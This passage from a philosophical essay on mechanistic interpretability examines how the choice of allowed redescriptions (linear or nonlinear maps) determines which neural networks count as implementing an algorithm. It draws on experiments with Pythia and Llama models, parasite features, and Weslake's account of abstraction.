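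The proof shows how to construct the redescription. Let h be a layer's activity for one input, s its activity for another, and φ the redescription, with coordinates φ₁, φ₂ and so on. An intervention replaces the first coordinate of h with the first coordinate of s, and then translates the result back into activity:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ₁(s), φ₂(h), φ₃(h), …)

Sutter and colleagues first choose φ so that each coordinate on its own identifies the layer's whole state. This is possible because the states are countable, while the real numbers are not. Any coordinate can then stand for any step of the algorithm, because the state contains all the information needed to compute that step. The mixed list of coordinates inside the brackets usually doesn't correspond to any input, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused pattern of activity, and they choose one that produces the output the algorithm requires.

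φ therefore contains the answers. The network only has to supply a different pattern for each input and at least one pattern for each output. This case is like the cup of tea, except that the translation is much more elaborate.

The second condition does exclude some networks. One is the network with hand-chosen weights that compares two pairs of numbers, because its first layer keeps only the difference within each pair. That layer responds identically to (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0). An algorithm that adds up all four numbers has to distinguish these inputs, since their totals are 0 and 2, so no redescription, however complicated, can make this network add up its inputs. Trained networks seem to discard less. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through their own small networks and never found two that produced the same activity. They also proved that transformers with random weights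 almost certainly keep all inputs distinct.

### Finding the mappings in practice

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable redescription exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find some by training. They used a harder version of the pair-comparison task, in which each item is a list of four numbers, and a three-layer network that solved it almost perfectly. To measure the fit with an algorithm, they swapped coordinates between inputs and checked how often the network's output matched the algorithm's. The fit with the algorithm that checks both pairs dropped substantially in the third layer when the redescriptions were linear (here, essentially rotations), but was nearly perfect in every layer when they were nonlinear (small neural networks). Even for networks with random weights, the most complex redescriptions achieved a fit of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

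Sutter and colleagues found more striking results in language models. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, again on completing sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. The algorithm checks whether the two names come in the same order both times and picks a name accordingly. With nonlinear redescriptions, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly before any training. With linear redescriptions, its fit to the largest model was close to perfect only once that model was fully trained. The perfect fit to untrained models goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

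One algorithm for comparing pairs, which begins by copying the first item, fit only about 50% even with nonlinear redescriptions. A redescription could fit it to 1,000 training examples but not to 1,280,000, probably because the redescription was too small to store everything that the proof requires. The redescriptions were difficult to learn mainly for this algorithm, although Geiger and colleagues report that Sutter and colleagues found learning them strikingly difficult.

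A more important limit was that no redescription worked for the random language model when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. The algorithm still fitted the trained model perfectly in that case.

### Range depends on the allowed mappings

These results mean that the range of an algorithm-level explanation is undefined until someone decides which redescriptions to allow. If C is the set of allowed redescriptions, the range of an algorithm H is

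R(H, C) = all possible systems L such that H matches φ(L) for some φ in C

Adding redescriptions to C often widens the range and never narrows it. If C contains every redescription, any two algorithms with the same outputs cover the same networks, at least among those that meet the theorem's conditions. "It checks each pair and compares the results" would then apply to the same networks as "it adds the numbers and checks whether the total is even". We would learn no more about these networks from either description than from "it gives the right answers", so Marr's algorithmic level would no longer be distinct from his computational level.

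The range of a weight-level explanation doesn't depend on C, because redescribing a network's activity doesn't change its weights. A generous choice of C therefore favours the algorithm-level explanation. But the 0.9 and 0.99 networks implement the equality check on 0s and 1s without any redescription, so the algorithm-level explanation is more abstract there whatever C we choose. For a trained network that matches an algorithm only after redescription, we have to specify C before we can claim that the algorithm-level explanation has the wider range.

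Weslake's non-redundancy condition excludes superfluous parts of an explanation. "It checks each pair and compares the results" has none, so the condition doesn't settle what to put in C. The problem is in the translation, which isn't part of the explanation. Strevens's requirement of cohesion comes closer. If we define cohesion as Rubenstein does, the patterns of activity that count as "equal" would have to form one connected region. But the nonlinear redescriptions that Sutter and colleagues trained are continuous in both directions, so they turn connected regions into connected regions, and cohesion alone gives us no reason to exclude them.

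### Allowing only linear mappings

Much work in interpretability allows only linear redescriptions. One reason, which Geiger and colleagues mention, is that later parts of the network can probably easily use any information that a linear map can extract. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adopts a stricter rule for comparing networks, under which the maps must be linear and must not magnify differences in activity.

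The best evidence for the linear rule comes from an experiment in which Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer. If A, B and C are three equalities to check, then

(A and B) or (B and C) = B and (A or C)

One algorithm works out the two "ands" on the left, and the other works out B and "A or C". Sutter and colleagues trained networks to follow one or the other, and then tested both algorithms on each network:

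| Algorithm trained into the network | Fit of that algorithm, linear maps | Fit of the other algorithm, linear maps | Nonlinear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | perfect | about 75% | almost no difference |
| B and (A or C) | perfect | about 65% | both perfect |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm, while nonlinear maps could hardly distinguish the two algorithms. But requiring the maps to be linear may be too strict for some networks. Small recurrent networks can store sequences in a form that no linear map can extract, though Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

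The rule may also be too lenient. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activity and make them look like one variable. In English, a verb depends on whether its subject is singular or plural, not on the subject's gender. Suppose that a language model has a quantity g, which is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and another quantity n, which makes the verb plural when it is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. Now redescribe the activity as

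u = g, v = n − 2g

This is linear, and we can reverse it with n = v + 2u. For "the man", u is −1 and v is 1. If we replace u with its value for "the woman", which is 1, n becomes 1 + 2 = 3 and the verb becomes plural. Gender now appears to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and they found one linking gender to verbs in the language model Pythia-1b. They found another that researchers could easily mistake for a real step in a calculation, in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Rotations had failed to reveal a variable for carrying the one, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to find it, and swapping its value changed the tens digit as expected. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1%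 after deleting two random dimensions. Networks sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't use the supposed variable. Rotations aren't completely safe either, since *Parasite Features* includes a similar theorem for them under stricter conditions.

The linear rule would be an addition to Weslake's account, because neither abstraction nor invariance gives a reason to prefer linear maps. Non-redundancy is more useful against parasite features. If the model adds almost as well without the supposed carry variable, that variable contributes little to explaining its ordinary answers. But Weslake would have to extend the non-redundancy condition from the parts of an explanation to the parts of the network matched with the explanation.

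### Requiring the right content

Another possible rule is that the states we match with an algorithm's steps must represent the right things. If a step checks whether two faces have the same expression, the matching state of the network should represent that they do. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for representation: the state must carry information about the faces, the network must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent them.

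The rule helps only if we can find out what a state represents without first deciding which algorithm the network follows. Geiger and colleagues think a state often gets its content from its causal role, and the causal roles we find depend on the redescription. A loose redescription will therefore produce too many contents as well as too many algorithms. An independent theory of content would avoid this problem, but Weslake would have to add one. That theory would go beyond the interventionist theory of explanation, which he wants to remain compatible with, and it would not apply to gases, which don't represent anything.

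### Judging by new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep a permissive definition of implementation and be stricter about what counts as a good explanation. They think that if we wanted to explain only one precisely specified behavior of one network at one time, we could hardly ask for more than the control a redescription gives us. They even suggest reading the 2025 theorem as good news, because it guarantees such control. This seems too generous, since we would have to work out φ before we could use that control, and φ already contains the algorithm's answers.

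But we usually also want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after further training, and a redescription that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to help with that. The test with new names illustrates this, because the match broke down for the random model but held for the trained one. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which locating variables with linear maps helped researchers predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

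Weslake already has much of this constraint, but it comes from invariance, not from non-redundancy. A match that fails when the names change holds under a narrow range of interventions, so the explanation based on it is not very invariant. However, he uses invariance to rank explanations, and here it would also have to help determine which systems an explanation applies to. Abstraction would then depend partly on invariance, since a network would add to an algorithm's range only if the match held for enough new inputs. Which inputs matter depends partly on what people want to predict, as Geiger and colleagues accept. But once we have fixed the inputs and the allowed redescriptions, whether a network matches an algorithm does not depend on anyone's interests.
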